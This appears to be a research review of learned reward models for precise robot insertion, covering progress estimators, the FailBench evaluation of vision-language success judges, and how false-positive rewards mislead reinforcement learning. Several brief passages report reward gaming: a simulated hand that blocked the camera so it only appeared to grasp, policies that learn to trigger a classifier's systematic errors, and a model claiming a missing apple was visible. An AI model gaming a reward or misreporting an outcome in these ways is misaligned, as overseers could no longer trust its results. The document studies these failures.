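During training, a policy can reach situations unlike any in the data, where the model may return a high value for no good reason. An optional check looks for disagreement between the estimate from the start, $\Phi_F$, and the estimate from the goal, $\Phi_B$. It divides their difference by their mean $\bar\Phi$ and turns the result into a weight:

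$$w = \exp\!\left(-\alpha \left(\frac{|\Phi_B - \Phi_F|}{\bar\Phi}\right)^{2}\right)$$

In one simulated experiment, the developers set $\alpha$ to 20. Estimates of 0.90 and 0.85 then give a weight of 0.94, so the system mostly uses the new values. Estimates of 0.90 and 0.50 give a weight of about 0.001, so the system keeps its previous progress value almost unchanged.

The check can catch an error only when the two estimates disagree, and both come from the same network and the same current images. If a module looks seated but is 1 mm short, its image will be far from the start image and close to the goal image, so both estimates will be high and will pass the check.

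### Results on eight real tasks

Robo-Dopamine combines potential-based shaping, which uses the progress estimate as the potential, with a reward of 1 for success. The system gives the success reward automatically once estimated progress reaches 0.95, so a person doesn't have to watch the robot. The shaping theorem doesn't guarantee that this success reward is correct. If the model estimates a progress of 0.96 for a near miss, the policy still receives the full reward.

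The eight real tasks included fitting a block with four holes over four pegs, putting a battery into a circuit, and capping a pen. The developers adapted the reward model to each task with one human demonstration, and a person corrected unsafe movements during training. The average success rate was 95.2%, compared with 68.0% for reinforcement learning with a sparse reward and 9.8% for a policy that imitated 50 demonstrations. Training took about 150 attempts, or an hour of robot time.

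In simulation, the final success rates were almost the same, at 81.0% and 79.9%, and the dense reward mainly made learning faster. Policies trained with it needed 395 attempts to reach 80% of their final success rate, compared with 560 for the sparse reward.

The developers then removed parts of the system and retrained it on three of the real tasks:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 85.0% |
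| Only the step-by-step estimate | 70.0% |
| Only the estimate from the start | 65.7% |
| Only the estimate from the goal | 62.5% |
| No adaptation to the new task | 63.2% |
| Plain progress differences instead of potential-based shaping | 41.3% |

The last row shows the largest loss. With the same reward model but plain progress differences, policies reached a fairly good state and stayed there, as the incentive to linger predicts. The loss of 22 points without adaptation shows that the general model isn't yet ready to use as is. Without the extra demonstration, it sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalised good ones.

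### Learning from stalls, drops and recoveries

The artificial regressions in Robometer and Robo-Dopamine come largely from reordering frames of successful recordings. The reordered frames can show a module moving backwards but not a cup falling, because no cup fell in the original recording. For their system, Event2Reward, Nie and colleagues instead collected real attempts and marked the moments when something went wrong.

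The dataset contains 72,592 recordings, selected from about 100,000, and 46,958 of them are failures. People and an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, annotated the recordings independently, and reviewers settled disagreements. The two sets of annotations agreed on the main type of event for 88% of a subset of 8,146 recordings, so even the direction of progress isn't always obvious from a video.

An annotator doesn't have to say how much progress remains after a mishap, only how one moment compares with another. Each type of event places a different limit on the model's estimates:

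| Event | Rule for the estimate |
|---|---|
| Stall | Stay within 0.02 of the value before the stall |
| Loss followed by recovery | Fall below the values before the loss and after the recovery |
| No further progress | Never rise above the last value reached |
| Loss without recovery | Fall at least 0.1 below the value before the loss |

Take a robot that has to move a cup from a table to a shelf. It lifts the cup, drops it, picks it up again and lifts it back to where it was. Let $p_a$ be the model's estimate just before the drop, $p_r$ its estimate after the recovery, and $p_t$ its estimate while the cup lies on the table. The loss is

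$$\ell(t) = \max\!\big(0,\; p_t - \min(p_a, p_r) + m\big)^2$$

where the margin $m$ is 0.1, or half of $\min(p_a, p_r)$ if that is smaller.

Suppose a model trained on time labels gives 0.60 before the drop, 0.65 while the cup is on the table, and 0.70 after the recovery. The smaller reference value is 0.60, so the loss is $(0.65 - 0.60 + 0.1)^2 = 0.0225$. The loss reaches zero once the estimate for the fallen cup is 0.50 or lower. The two reference values are held fixed, so training lowers the estimate for the fallen cup instead of raising the others.

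The correction changes the sign of the reward for dropping the cup. With the team's discount factor of 0.999 for real robots, the original estimates give a shaping reward of $0.999 \times 0.65 - 0.60 \approx +0.05$. The corrected estimate of 0.50 gives about −0.10.

These rules can't replace time labels, because they barely constrain the overall scale of the values. A version trained further on the rules alone gave every frame almost the same value, with an average range of 0.002 within an attempt. Many of its comparisons were correct, but the differences were too small to guide a policy. Event2Reward therefore uses time labels for smooth successes and the rules for everything else.

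### Do comparisons between whole attempts help a policy?

Nie and colleagues compared their rules with Robometer's kind of supervision by training versions of one model on the same recordings, then using each version to train policies on four simulated tasks. The policies' success rate, averaged over all of training, was 19.6% with time labels alone, 19.4% with added comparisons between attempts, and 36.7% with the rules about events.

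The comparisons didn't help, even though the model learned to pick the successful attempt out of a pair 95% of the time. The reward depends on changes from one moment to the next, and a comparison between two attempts doesn't show which moment made the difference.

This seems to contradict the Robometer results, in which comparisons greatly improved the ranking of attempts, and policies learned faster on two simulated tasks. Part of the explanation is that ranking uses the final estimate, while shaping uses every change in the estimate during an attempt. The experiments also differed in scale and method, since Nie and colleagues used a few thousand recordings and left out Robometer's reversed videos and mismatched instructions. Their result is good evidence that a high ranking score isn't enough, but not that comparisons are useless.

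Event labels also left many errors. In recordings where the robot lost progress and never regained it, the version with only time labels correctly gave a lower value after the loss in 42% of comparisons. Adding the rules raised this only to 54%.

### Precise insertion, with a person judging success

Nie and colleagues compared Event2Reward and Robometer on three real insertion tasks. The arm had to insert a plug, a memory module and an Ethernet connector that it first had to pick up. The team adapted both methods to each task with the same five successful and five flawed attempts. Marking the events in the flawed attempts took about a minute per task. After 30 minutes of training, the average success rate was 60.0% with Event2Reward and 37.8% with Robometer.

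In all of these runs, a human operator gave the success reward, and the learned models only provided guidance during the task. The experiment shows that better progress estimates can speed up precise insertion when a person judges the outcome. It doesn't test whether Event2Reward could recognise a fully seated module by itself, whereas RoboReward, Robometer and Robo-Dopamine had to recognise success in their own robot experiments.

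On three less precise tasks, such as stacking bowls, the difference was smaller. Event2Reward reached 90.0% and Robometer 81.7%.

### When one system is another's baseline

The same reward model can look much weaker in another team's experiment than in its developers' own.

| System | Developers' result | Result in another team's tests | Differences in the setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 50% and 80% on two real tasks | 55% and 20% on two other tasks | Smaller model, which also had to decide when a stage was complete |
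| Robo-Dopamine, real robots | 95.2% on eight tasks | At most 37.8% on three insertion tasks | Half the training time, no human corrections after the first ten attempts |
| Robo-Dopamine, simulation | 81.0%, against 79.9% with a sparse reward | 64.0%, against 66.4% with a sparse reward | Different starting policy and training algorithm |
| Robometer | 85% and 70% on two real tasks | 37.8% on three insertion tasks | More precise tasks, a person judging success |

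The figure of "at most 37.8%" follows from Nie and colleagues' report that Robometer was, on average, the best of the other learned rewards. Liang and colleagues also tested how well Robo-Dopamine orders the frames of successful videos. They measured a correlation of 0.80 in new scenes, while its developers report averages of 0.94 to 0.96 on their own test data. But Robo-Dopamine was designed to use an image of the finished task, which Liang and colleagues left out to match the other models in their test.

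Differences in tasks and training time explain much of the table, so the percentages in a row aren't directly comparable. The comparison with a sparse reward in the same experiment is more informative. Nie and colleagues made it on four sets of ten simulated tasks from LIBERO, a standard robot benchmark:

| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse only | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% |
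| With Robo-Dopamine | 36.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 31.7% |
| With Robometer | 34.0% | 60.6% | 56.4% | 40.9% |
| With Event2Reward | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% |

Robometer and Robo-Dopamine helped on two sets of tasks and gave no benefit on the other two. On the Goal tasks, policies trained with Robometer scored ten points lower than policies trained without a learned reward. All the learned rewards used potential-based shaping, and the simulator judged success, so the best possible policy was the same with or without them. Misleading progress estimates most likely lowered the scores by slowing learning within the fixed training budget.

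Each of these comparisons comes from the team that built the winning system, and that team probably knew how to get the best results from its own model. An independent test of all four on the same precise tasks would be stronger evidence.

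## Why are learned rewards noisy in high-precision manipulation?

One independent comparison of reward models exists, but it tests only their final verdict on an attempt. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, asking each model whether the robot had completed the instructed task. Six were general-purpose models, two were trained for general robot work, and five were trained specifically to detect robot failures. Twelve of the sources show real robots. Three quarters of the failures occurred naturally, and people staged the rest or created them by editing recordings. The teams that collected the data supplied the success labels.

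Each score is a balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model judges correctly. Guessing therefore scores 0.50.

| Model | All sources | Contact-rich assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

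Even the model with the best overall score would give unreliable rewards early in training. Suppose a policy succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and the model judges 77% of successes and 77% of failures correctly. It would correctly reward 7.7% of all attempts and wrongly reward 20.7%, so almost three quarters of its rewards would be false. If it judged only 60% of successes and failures correctly, 86% of its rewards would be false.

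The assembly recordings come from REASSEMBLE, a dataset by Sliwowski, Jadav and colleagues (2025) in which people steered a robot arm through assembly and disassembly on a standard task board. FailBench uses only 124 of them, so each assembly score has a margin of error of about ±0.09. In later runs with slightly different settings, Gemma scored 0.61, and 0.65 when the team blacked out the irrelevant part of the image. The best scores are therefore a little better than guessing, and the models' ranking on assembly means little.

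FailBench measures how unreliable these verdicts are but doesn't isolate the reason. Navasardyan and colleagues suggest that assembly is hard either because the objects are small and the movements precise, or because the models lack knowledge of the board. Their sample also mixes eight kinds of failure, including missed grasps and failed pulls, so not every case depends on the last millimetre of movement. Several causes probably contribute, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

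### A 2 mm gap can be narrower than a pixel

If an image $N$ pixels wide shows a scene of width $W$, a gap of width $g$ seen from the side covers

$$n = \frac{N\,g}{W}$$

pixels. For a memory module 2 mm short of its seat, this gives:

| Width of the scene | 128-pixel image | 512-pixel image |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 2.6 pixels | 10.2 pixels |
| 25 cm | 1.0 pixel | 4.1 pixels |
| 50 cm | 0.5 pixels | 2.0 pixels |
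| 1 m | 0.3 pixels | 1.0 pixel |

A gap of half a pixel still darkens the row of pixels it runs through. Along a module about 13 cm long, that is 34 pixels in the 50 cm scene, or about 0.2% of the image, and a shadow or a reflection on the connector can change them just as much. Navasardyan and colleagues similarly estimate that a few dozen pixels show whether a peg is seated when the camera covers the whole workspace.

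To try to improve the verdicts, one model looked at four frames and the instruction and, without knowing the outcome, drew a rectangle around the region that would show it. A second model then judged the recording cropped to that rectangle. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, average balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points, from 0.773 to 0.797. Accuracy on assembly also rose by 2.3 points, but cropping corrected 12 verdicts there and made 9 correct ones wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

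Across all sources, cropping corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. It reversed the verdict on about 18% of the attempts, even though the robot's actions were the same. For a reward, that instability matters at least as much as the small average gain.

The crop probably helped by removing distractions. In a version with Gemma as the judge, the full image scored 0.768, the crop 0.787, and the full image with everything outside the rectangle blacked out 0.784. Blacking out the surroundings worked almost as well as cropping, even though it left the important region at its original size. Enlarging the crop to the original image size lowered the score to 0.774. None of these versions contains detail that the camera hadn't recorded, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a closer camera would help, and the effect of resolution itself is still inferred from the arithmetic.

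### Smaller steps are harder to judge

A progress model has to tell success from failure, and also a slightly better state from a slightly worse one. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called RoboPulse. Each of its 1,800 cases shows two moments from the same recording, and the model has to decide whether the second is further along or further back. RoboPulse measures the change in progress between the two moments in hops, the scale that Robo-Dopamine uses.

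| Model | Small steps | Medium steps | Large steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| VLAC, a progress model | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Half of the cases show progress and half show regression, so the score for guessing is again 0.50. The general models do little or no better than guessing on small steps.

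Robo-Dopamine's 0.80 looks much more encouraging, but it comes mostly from simulation and from recordings made with hand-held grippers. Its accuracy on small steps by real robots was 0.66 in the results table, although the paper's text reports more than 0.75 in every setting. The two teams also share members, and Robo-Dopamine was trained to predict hops.

RoboPulse measures steps relative to the task, not in millimetres, so a small step in a long task may be several centimetres. Ji and colleagues also removed intervals in which progress was negligible, went back and forth, or was hard to annotate. They would probably have removed an interval in which a module presses against the rim of its slot and barely moves, so the benchmark probably leaves out some of the hardest moments in an insertion.

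### Can images replace exact positions?

A simulator allows a cleaner test because it can calculate the correct reward for every frame. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could predict dense rewards from images as precisely as a formula computes them from privileged state. They kept an existing 21-million-parameter image network unchanged and used it to turn each image into a grid of numerical descriptions called embeddings. They then trained a small additional network to predict a score from the instruction and the embeddings of two camera images.

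Training used pairs of states from the same task, with the two states in each pair ranked by the simulator's reward. The loss has the same form as in learning from human preferences. The data covered 24 simulated tasks, such as opening doors and pressing buttons.

On new recordings of these tasks, the model ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly when their rewards differed by 6% to 70% of the task's range. Accuracy was lower for smaller differences. It also fell for the largest differences, which should have been the easiest, and the team attributes this to how it made the recordings. An expert policy solved the task and random movements then undid it, so two frames could look almost the same even though only one showed a solved task. For instance, the model couldn't identify the exact frame in which an object slipped out of the gripper.

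The order of states was also much less accurate in recordings of random movements than in recordings of expert movements. Rewards stay low when a robot moves at random, so they differ very little between states. A policy that starts from scratch produces this kind of data.

Krack and colleagues then trained policies on eight of the tasks, using the model's score for potential-based shaping and the simulator to determine success. Most of the tasks needed a dense reward, and the learned reward could provide it. No policy solved the assembly task, but the exact dense reward didn't help there either, so the failure can't be attributed to the images. Their results suggest that learned rewards work fairly well for ordinary tasks. In precise tasks, they are weak where rewards differ only slightly and where states look alike, and a near miss can involve both.

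### One view can hide depth and contact

The pixel calculation assumed a view from the side. If the line of sight makes an angle $\alpha$ with the direction of insertion, the gap appears shorter:

$$n = \frac{N\,g\,\sin\alpha}{W}$$

A wrist camera often looks almost along the direction in which the arm pushes. At 20° from that direction, a 2 mm gap looks like one of 0.7 mm. In a 128-pixel crop of a 10 cm scene, it covers 0.9 pixels, compared with 2.6 when seen from the side. At 0°, the module doesn't shift in the image as it goes in, and only its apparent size changes slightly.

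People also misjudge grasps when they can't see depth. In 2017, OpenAI used human preferences to train a simulated hand to grasp an object, but the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

Navasardyan and colleagues found a similar case in a recording of a real arm that was supposed to put grapes into a box. The gripper never closed. From one camera the grapes seemed to be between its jaws, but two other cameras showed them still on the table. Gemma labeled the attempt a success despite receiving all three views. Extra cameras can help, as they did for Robo-Dopamine, but only if the model detects that the views conflict.

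When the camera can't see the contact between parts, training can't remove all of the reward's errors. Suppose a module is seated in 70% of the attempts that produce a certain camera image and unseated in the other 30%. The best possible classifier returns 0.7 for that image. With a threshold of 0.5, it rewards every such attempt, and 30% of those rewards are false. More images from the same camera would make the 0.7 estimate more exact but wouldn't reduce the false rewards.

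Force readings often contain information that the image lacks. *Task aware Dynamic Movement Primitives for failure detection and recovery* (2026) describes a real arm that recognised failed peg insertions from unusual forces, with the peg up to 3 mm from the centre of the hole. The system learned what normal forces look like from a single human demonstration. REASSEMBLE includes force, torque and sound as well as video, but FailBench gives the models only the video, so FailBench can't show whether the same models would do better with a contact signal.

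A visual check can correctly judge that a robot completed its task and still miss damage to the object. SoftVTBench, summarized beside Le Fil Robotique's *REBOOT* (2026), is a benchmark for handling soft objects that counts an attempt as successful only if the robot doesn't deform the object too much. Across the 12 combinations of policy and sensors tested, the robot squeezed or bent the object beyond its limit in 0.7% to 24% of the attempts that passed the ordinary success check.

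FailBench supports the role of contact less directly than its headline suggests. It reports that models do well when success depends on which object moved and poorly when it depends on contact, but this contrast comes from reading a small share of the errors without a fixed procedure, because the 14 sources share no list of failure types. The low scores on assembly tasks fit this explanation, but nobody has yet sorted all the recordings by the evidence needed to judge them and compared the scores.

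### Ambiguous evidence counts as success

When a model can't see the outcome of an attempt, it could withhold the reward, but in its written reasoning Gemma tends to judge the attempt a success. Gemma is the strongest model in FailBench whose reasoning could be read. Its reasoning about a failed stacking attempt ends with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another case, it accepted a bolt as inserted after the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway.

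Some errors contradict the recording rather than resolve an ambiguity in the robot's favor. In one recording, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl stays empty until the end, but Gemma's reasoning includes the claim that the apple is clearly visible inside it.

This bias makes near misses especially likely to earn a false positive reward, because they contain nearly everything that usually goes with success. It is uncertain how widespread the bias is, because Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of only one model and assume that the others work similarly. Gemini recognised 12 of 30 recorded failures in the main test and 17 in a later run, which fits a bias towards success. But two of the specialised detectors have the opposite bias and answer "failure" to almost everything, so as rewards they would mostly produce false negatives.

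### Training data contain few near misses

*RoboFailAtlas* (2026) notes that many robot datasets contain few errors, retries and recoveries. In REASSEMBLE, 516 of the 4,551 segments (11%) are failures. FailBench drew its sample from part of RH20T, a large collection of human-steered robot recordings, and failures make up about 7% of that part.

The number of near misses among these failures is unknown, since few datasets label them separately. Where datasets do have an intermediate category, it doesn't fit a yes-or-no label, so FailBench left out the attempts that RoboReward's benchmark scores 4 out of 5, the "suboptimal" attempts from another source, and the partial successes from Robometer's data. In the failures it took from RoboArena, the robot had completed only about a quarter or half of the task. These choices make the labels more dependable, but they also remove many attempts close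 to success. A score of 0.77 may therefore be too optimistic for near misses.

Real policies regularly produce near misses. *WorldGuide* (2026) collected failures by running policies saved before training was complete. On real robots, many of these failures looked almost the same as successes until a critical moment, when the gripper missed the object or let go too early. A reward model trained mainly on obvious failures must score more of these near misses as the policy improves.

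Preparing the data can also remove small differences. Krack and colleagues treat two samples as duplicates if the gripper positions are less than 1 cm apart and the rewards differ by less than 1% of the task's range. This keeps thousands of similar frames from dominating the training. But in ManiSkill's reward for peg insertion, a 5 mm misalignment at the face of the box lowers the reward by only 0.9% of its maximum, so the rule would treat a peg that can enter the hole and one that can't as duplicates. Krack and colleagues didn't train on that task, but the problem would affect any model that learns from a reward formula that is nearly flat around the hole.

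An experiment on an industrial task suggests that failures missing from the training data do cause errors. *FailureGen* (2026) starts with 80 real recordings of a two-armed robot handling reels of electronic parts and creates more failures by transferring the motion of real ones into successful recordings. A detector trained only on the real recordings recognised 28 of 36 failures and raised false alarms in 5 of 41 clean attempts. With the generated failures added, it recognised 33 and raised no false alarms. These failures were missed pickups, slips and drops, all easier to see than a connector that stops 1 mm short of full insertion.

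REBOOT would be a better source of precise failures. It contains 2,160 demonstrations of 18 precision assembly tasks, each divided into five phases such as aligning and engaging the part. According to Le Fil Robotique, half are expert demonstrations, and the other half reproduce failures seen when trained policies ran on real robots and then show an expert recovering from them. *FailPoint-X* (2026) lists 1,080 failures and as many recoveries, all by one operator. If the failures are spread evenly, each phase of each task has 12.

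So far REBOOT has tested only policies. Its results show the phase in which each of three kinds of policy tends to fail, but not whether a reward model would detect those failures. Running reward models on the same recordings would give the precision-specific measurement that RoboPulse and FailBench lack.

### Labels are probably least reliable at the boundary

Training labels can be wrong as well as scarce. Suppose a person estimates a module's depth from video, and their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 mm. They will label a module that is 0.5 mm short of fully seated as seated 31% of the time, one that is 2 mm short 2% of the time, and one that is 5 mm short almost never. A different standard deviation would change these percentages, but the wrong labels would still be concentrated near the boundary between success and failure, where a precise task needs accurate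 labels.

The claim that labels are worst close to success is very plausible, but it is an inference that published agreement figures don't test directly. For *RoboRecover* (2026), three annotators independently reviewed recordings in which a robot had gone off course. They agreed about 92% of the time on the stage at which the robot should recover and about 83% of the time on the type of deviation. Nie and colleagues' human and machine labels agreed 88% of the time. People and models therefore disagree noticeably even about what went wrong, but neither study reports how agreement changes close to success.

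Progress labels have a similar weakness, because elapsed time is a poor measure of how much a small correction achieved. *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (2026) estimates progress from imprecise demonstrations without treating every action as equally useful. Its labels raised success rates by a factor of up to 3.5 on a high-precision peg task and up to 5 on inserting a charger. Those are the best cases, but gains this large suggest that poor labels cause a good part of the difficulty on precise tasks.

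### Specialised training can make a model worse elsewhere

Reward models also make more errors on robots, cameras and tasks that differ from their training data. FailBench compared each of the five specialised failure detectors with the general model it was built from.

| Specialised detector | Its score | Score of its base model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.619 | 0.675 |
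| ViFailback | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense | 0.503 | 0.506 |

All five scored below their base models, although two of the differences are too small to matter. Guardian is the clearest example. On the two sources its own developers had created, it scored 0.742 and 0.850, far above its base model's 0.578 and 0.560. On the other eleven sources, it averaged 0.596, compared with 0.639 for the base model. Training made Guardian much better on its developers' kind of data but reduced its general ability somewhat.

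RoboReward did no better than its base model on clips from its own benchmark. Both scored 0.71, even though RoboReward's developers had measured a clear drop in average error. These results are compatible because a model can get closer to the right score on average without getting better at separating success from failure, which a sparse reward requires.

Published scores can also hide the problem. RoboFAC's reported accuracy is 80.6%, but 79.7% of its test recordings were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have done nearly as well. On FailBench's balanced sample of recordings from RoboFAC's own source, the model correctly identified all 30 failures but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

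General models' scores also vary between sources. GPT-4o scored 0.89 in another team's test on recordings of one robot but averaged 0.69 in FailBench. Gemini 3 Flash ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 across the real sources that contain both outcomes. A robotics team therefore can't use an average over other people's tasks to predict how reliable a reward model will be on the team's own connector.

Progress estimates are also less accurate on new tasks. Krack and colleagues trained their model on opening a drawer but not on closing it. The share of pairs it ranked correctly fell from 0.93 for opening to 0.51 for closing. The drop exaggerates the failure, because the simulator's reward for closing is nearly all-or-nothing, so there is little to rank when the robot moves at random. On expert recordings, where the comparison is fairer, the rank correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.72.

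### Will larger models remove the problem?

Larger models do judge robot videos better overall. FailBench included three sizes of the same model, Qwen3-VL, which makes for a fair comparison:

| Size of Qwen3-VL | All sources | Contact-rich assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 4 billion parameters | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.69 | 0.49 |

Quadrupling the model size raised the overall score by 16 points but produced no measurable improvement on assembly. With only 124 assembly recordings, a gain of a few points could have gone undetected, but probably not one of 16. Gemma, which has 31 billion parameters, scored higher on assembly than all three, so size or better training may still help somewhat.

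Combining models by majority vote didn't help much either, even though the 13 models make fairly different mistakes, many of which a vote might have cancelled. The vote of the best three scored 0.78 overall and 0.55 on assembly. The best single model in that test scored 0.76 overall.

FailBench's evidence that more reasoning doesn't reduce the bias towards success is weaker than its abstract implies. The claim is based on wrong answers coming with longer reasoning. Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones. But difficult recordings may lead to both longer reasoning and more errors. Testing whether reasoning helps would have required giving the same model different amounts of it on the same recordings.

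The models in FailBench are also no longer the strongest available. *RoboBuilder* (Blukis, Khorrami and Tremblay, 2026) tested a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, by having it control a simulated robot. On short assembly tasks, it placed parts within 1 mm in only 1.8% of cases. On longer tasks, it couldn't complete any assembly within 2 mm, even with the parts' design files. This is only indirect evidence about rewards, because placing a part is harder than judging whether someone else has placed it. But it does show that a model with great general ability can still lack millimetre precision.

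Stronger models can judge assembly better only if the recordings show whether the module is seated. If the gap left by an unseated module is visible but current models overlook it, a stronger model can learn to find it. If seated and unseated modules produce the same image, no model can tell them apart without another view or another sensor. FailBench doesn't report how well humans do on the assembly videos, but people who had not seen the robot could judge them to find out which is the case. A human score of 0.95 would mean that models have a lot of room to improve, while a score near 0.60 would mean that the videos lack the necessary evidence.

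## What does a false reward do to the policy?

Even a small error rate adds up when a success classifier checks every frame of an attempt. Suppose the classifier wrongly reports success on 1% of frames that show an unseated memory module, independently each time. Over a failed attempt of 100 frames, the chance of at least one false reward is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

With an error rate of 0.1% per frame, the chance of at least one false positive in a failed attempt is still 9.5%. If the training program ends an attempt at the first positive frame, it counts these percentages of failed attempts as successes.

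In practice, neighbouring frames look almost the same, so the classifier tends to repeat its mistakes. If each block of ten frames gets a single label, there are ten chances for an error in a failed attempt instead of 100, and the chance of at least one false reward falls from 63% to 9.6%. The average number of wrong frames stays at one per failed attempt, because each error now covers ten frames.

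Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because the policy can learn to trigger them. Suppose the classifier wrongly reports success only when the module is wedged at one angle, which happens in 1% of an untrained policy's attempts. A test on all of the untrained policy's attempts would show a very low error rate. But if the policy learns to wedge the module at that angle nearly every time, the classifier will reward nearly every failure.

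### When successes are rare, most rewards are false

Judging each attempt only once keeps errors from building up over frames. But FailBench's best overall score of 0.77 implies that many rewards would still be false when a policy rarely succeeds. The table shows how the share of correct rewards changes as the policy improves, if the judge is right about 77% of successes and 77% of failures.

| Policy's success rate | Attempts correctly rewarded | Attempts falsely rewarded | Share of "success" verdicts that are correct |
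|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9% | 21.9% | 15% |
| 20% | 15.4% | 18.4% | 46% |
| 50% | 38.5% | 11.5% | 77% |
| 90% | 69.3% | 2.3% | 97% |

For 90% of the verdicts to be correct at a success rate of 5%, the judge could wrongly accept only about 0.45% of failures.

A policy can still learn from rewards that are mostly false, as long as the errors are random. In the example, a success earns a reward 77% of the time and a failure 23% of the time, so success still brings more reward on average. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) analyses this case for language models, using a training method that compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The paper shows that the policy improves if successes are rewarded at a higher rate than failures, and gets worse if they are rewarded at a lower rate. The first rate minus the second is called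 Youden's index.

They tested this on a model that writes Python programs, by randomly reversing test verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the problems on the first try. Training with correct verdicts raised this to 20.8%, and training with an index of 0.7 raised it to 18.6%. At an index of 0 the model barely improved, to 13.4%, and at −0.1 it fell to 0.16%. A judge with 77% accuracy on both classes has an index of 0.54. FailBench's best score on assembly, 0.60, gives an index of 0.20, so even purely random errors at that rate would make learning much slower.

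Some correlated errors do less damage than independent ones. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also trained a language model to write programs, and reversed 10% of the verdicts in two ways. When they reversed the verdicts on whole groups of answers to the same problem, the best score was 0.891, close to the 0.900 for training without errors. When they reversed verdicts individually, it was 0.864. A reversed group pushes the policy in the opposite direction to the correct one, but the other 90% of groups still push it the right way. Most of these comparisons rest on a few training runs. The errors also changed each time the model saw a problem, unlike those of a classifier that always misjudges the same wedged module.

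### How a false reward spreads to earlier states

Many algorithms carry a reward back to earlier actions by moving $Q(s,a)$, their estimate of the return that follows action $a$ in state $s$, towards

$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

Suppose the arm jams the module 1 mm short of its seat 30 steps after the starting action, and the classifier gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. The first update raises the estimate for the final action towards 1. Later updates raise the estimate for the action just before it towards 0.97, for the action ten steps before the final one towards 0.74, and for the starting action towards 0.40. The estimates for these earlier actions become wrong even though the classifier labelled the earlier frames correctly. Algorithms that reuse stored experience can repeat these updates many times from a single recording.

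Seating the module properly might take 50 steps, because the arm has to back off and realign. Seating is then worth $0.97^{50}$, or about 0.22, from the starting position, so jamming the module looks almost twice as good. Even if the classifier rewarded the jam only 60% of the time, jamming would still look better, at 0.24.

A false negative usually does less harm than a false positive because it doesn't reward a failure. If a reflection keeps the classifier from detecting one seated module, the policy can still earn rewards from other successes. A false positive makes the policy more likely to repeat the failure it rewarded, and if the error is systematic, each repetition earns another false reward.

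### Early evidence that false positives hurt more

In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) compared the effects of false positive and false negative rewards on a robot arm that had to move its gripper to a target position. The correct reward was positive if the gripper came within a small distance of the target. In one set of runs, they changed negative rewards to positive with a fixed probability, and in another they changed positive rewards to negative. The arm still learned with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as the rate of false positives rose.

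Part of this difference arises because few steps end at the target, so the same error rate produces far more false positives than false negatives. If 2% of steps end at the target, reversing 10% of the negative rewards creates 9.8 false positives per 100 steps, and only 17% of the positive rewards are then correct. Reversing 10% of the positive rewards instead creates 0.2 false negatives per 100 steps, and every remaining positive reward is correct.

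Lin and colleagues then designed a reward with no false positives, which is positive only if the camera image exactly matches an image of the goal. Since two images almost never match exactly, they also relabelled some stored attempts with the state the robot reached as the goal. Policies trained this way learned tasks such as pushing a rope into a given shape, and did about as well as policies whose rewards used the true state.

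Huang and colleagues studied the same question in games, using learned rewards from a vision-language model that compared the agent's behaviour with written instructions. In Minigrid, a navigation game, an agent trained with one of these rewards scored 12.4, lower than the 24.9 scored by an agent without it. An agent with a bonus for exploring new situations scored 55.5. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to fetch a key, agents received the learned reward for falling off cliffs.

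To separate the two kinds of error, the team built two artificial reward models from correct information about the game. One rewarded only correct subgoals but left some out. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a single reward of 0.1 at places across a chosen share of the map. The false rewards lowered the final score more than the missing ones did. The comparison is uneven, though, because a given percentage of the map can contain many more places than the same percentage of the subgoals.

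Their theory treats the learned reward as an estimate of future return. Overestimates raise an upper bound on the policy's loss, but underestimates don't change it. A higher bound doesn't prove that the loss will be larger. More direct evidence comes from a version of the reward given only once, and only above a strict threshold. It raised the Minigrid score from 12.4 to 31.2 but didn't help in Montezuma's Revenge, where the score went from 0.142 to 0.137.

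### Systematic false positives can stop learning

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a reward consistently accepts a certain kind of failure, which random reversals and scattered bonuses don't show. The experiments use language models that add and subtract decimal numbers. One of the faulty checkers accepts any answer close enough to the correct one, similar to a classifier that accepts a module 1 mm short of its seat.

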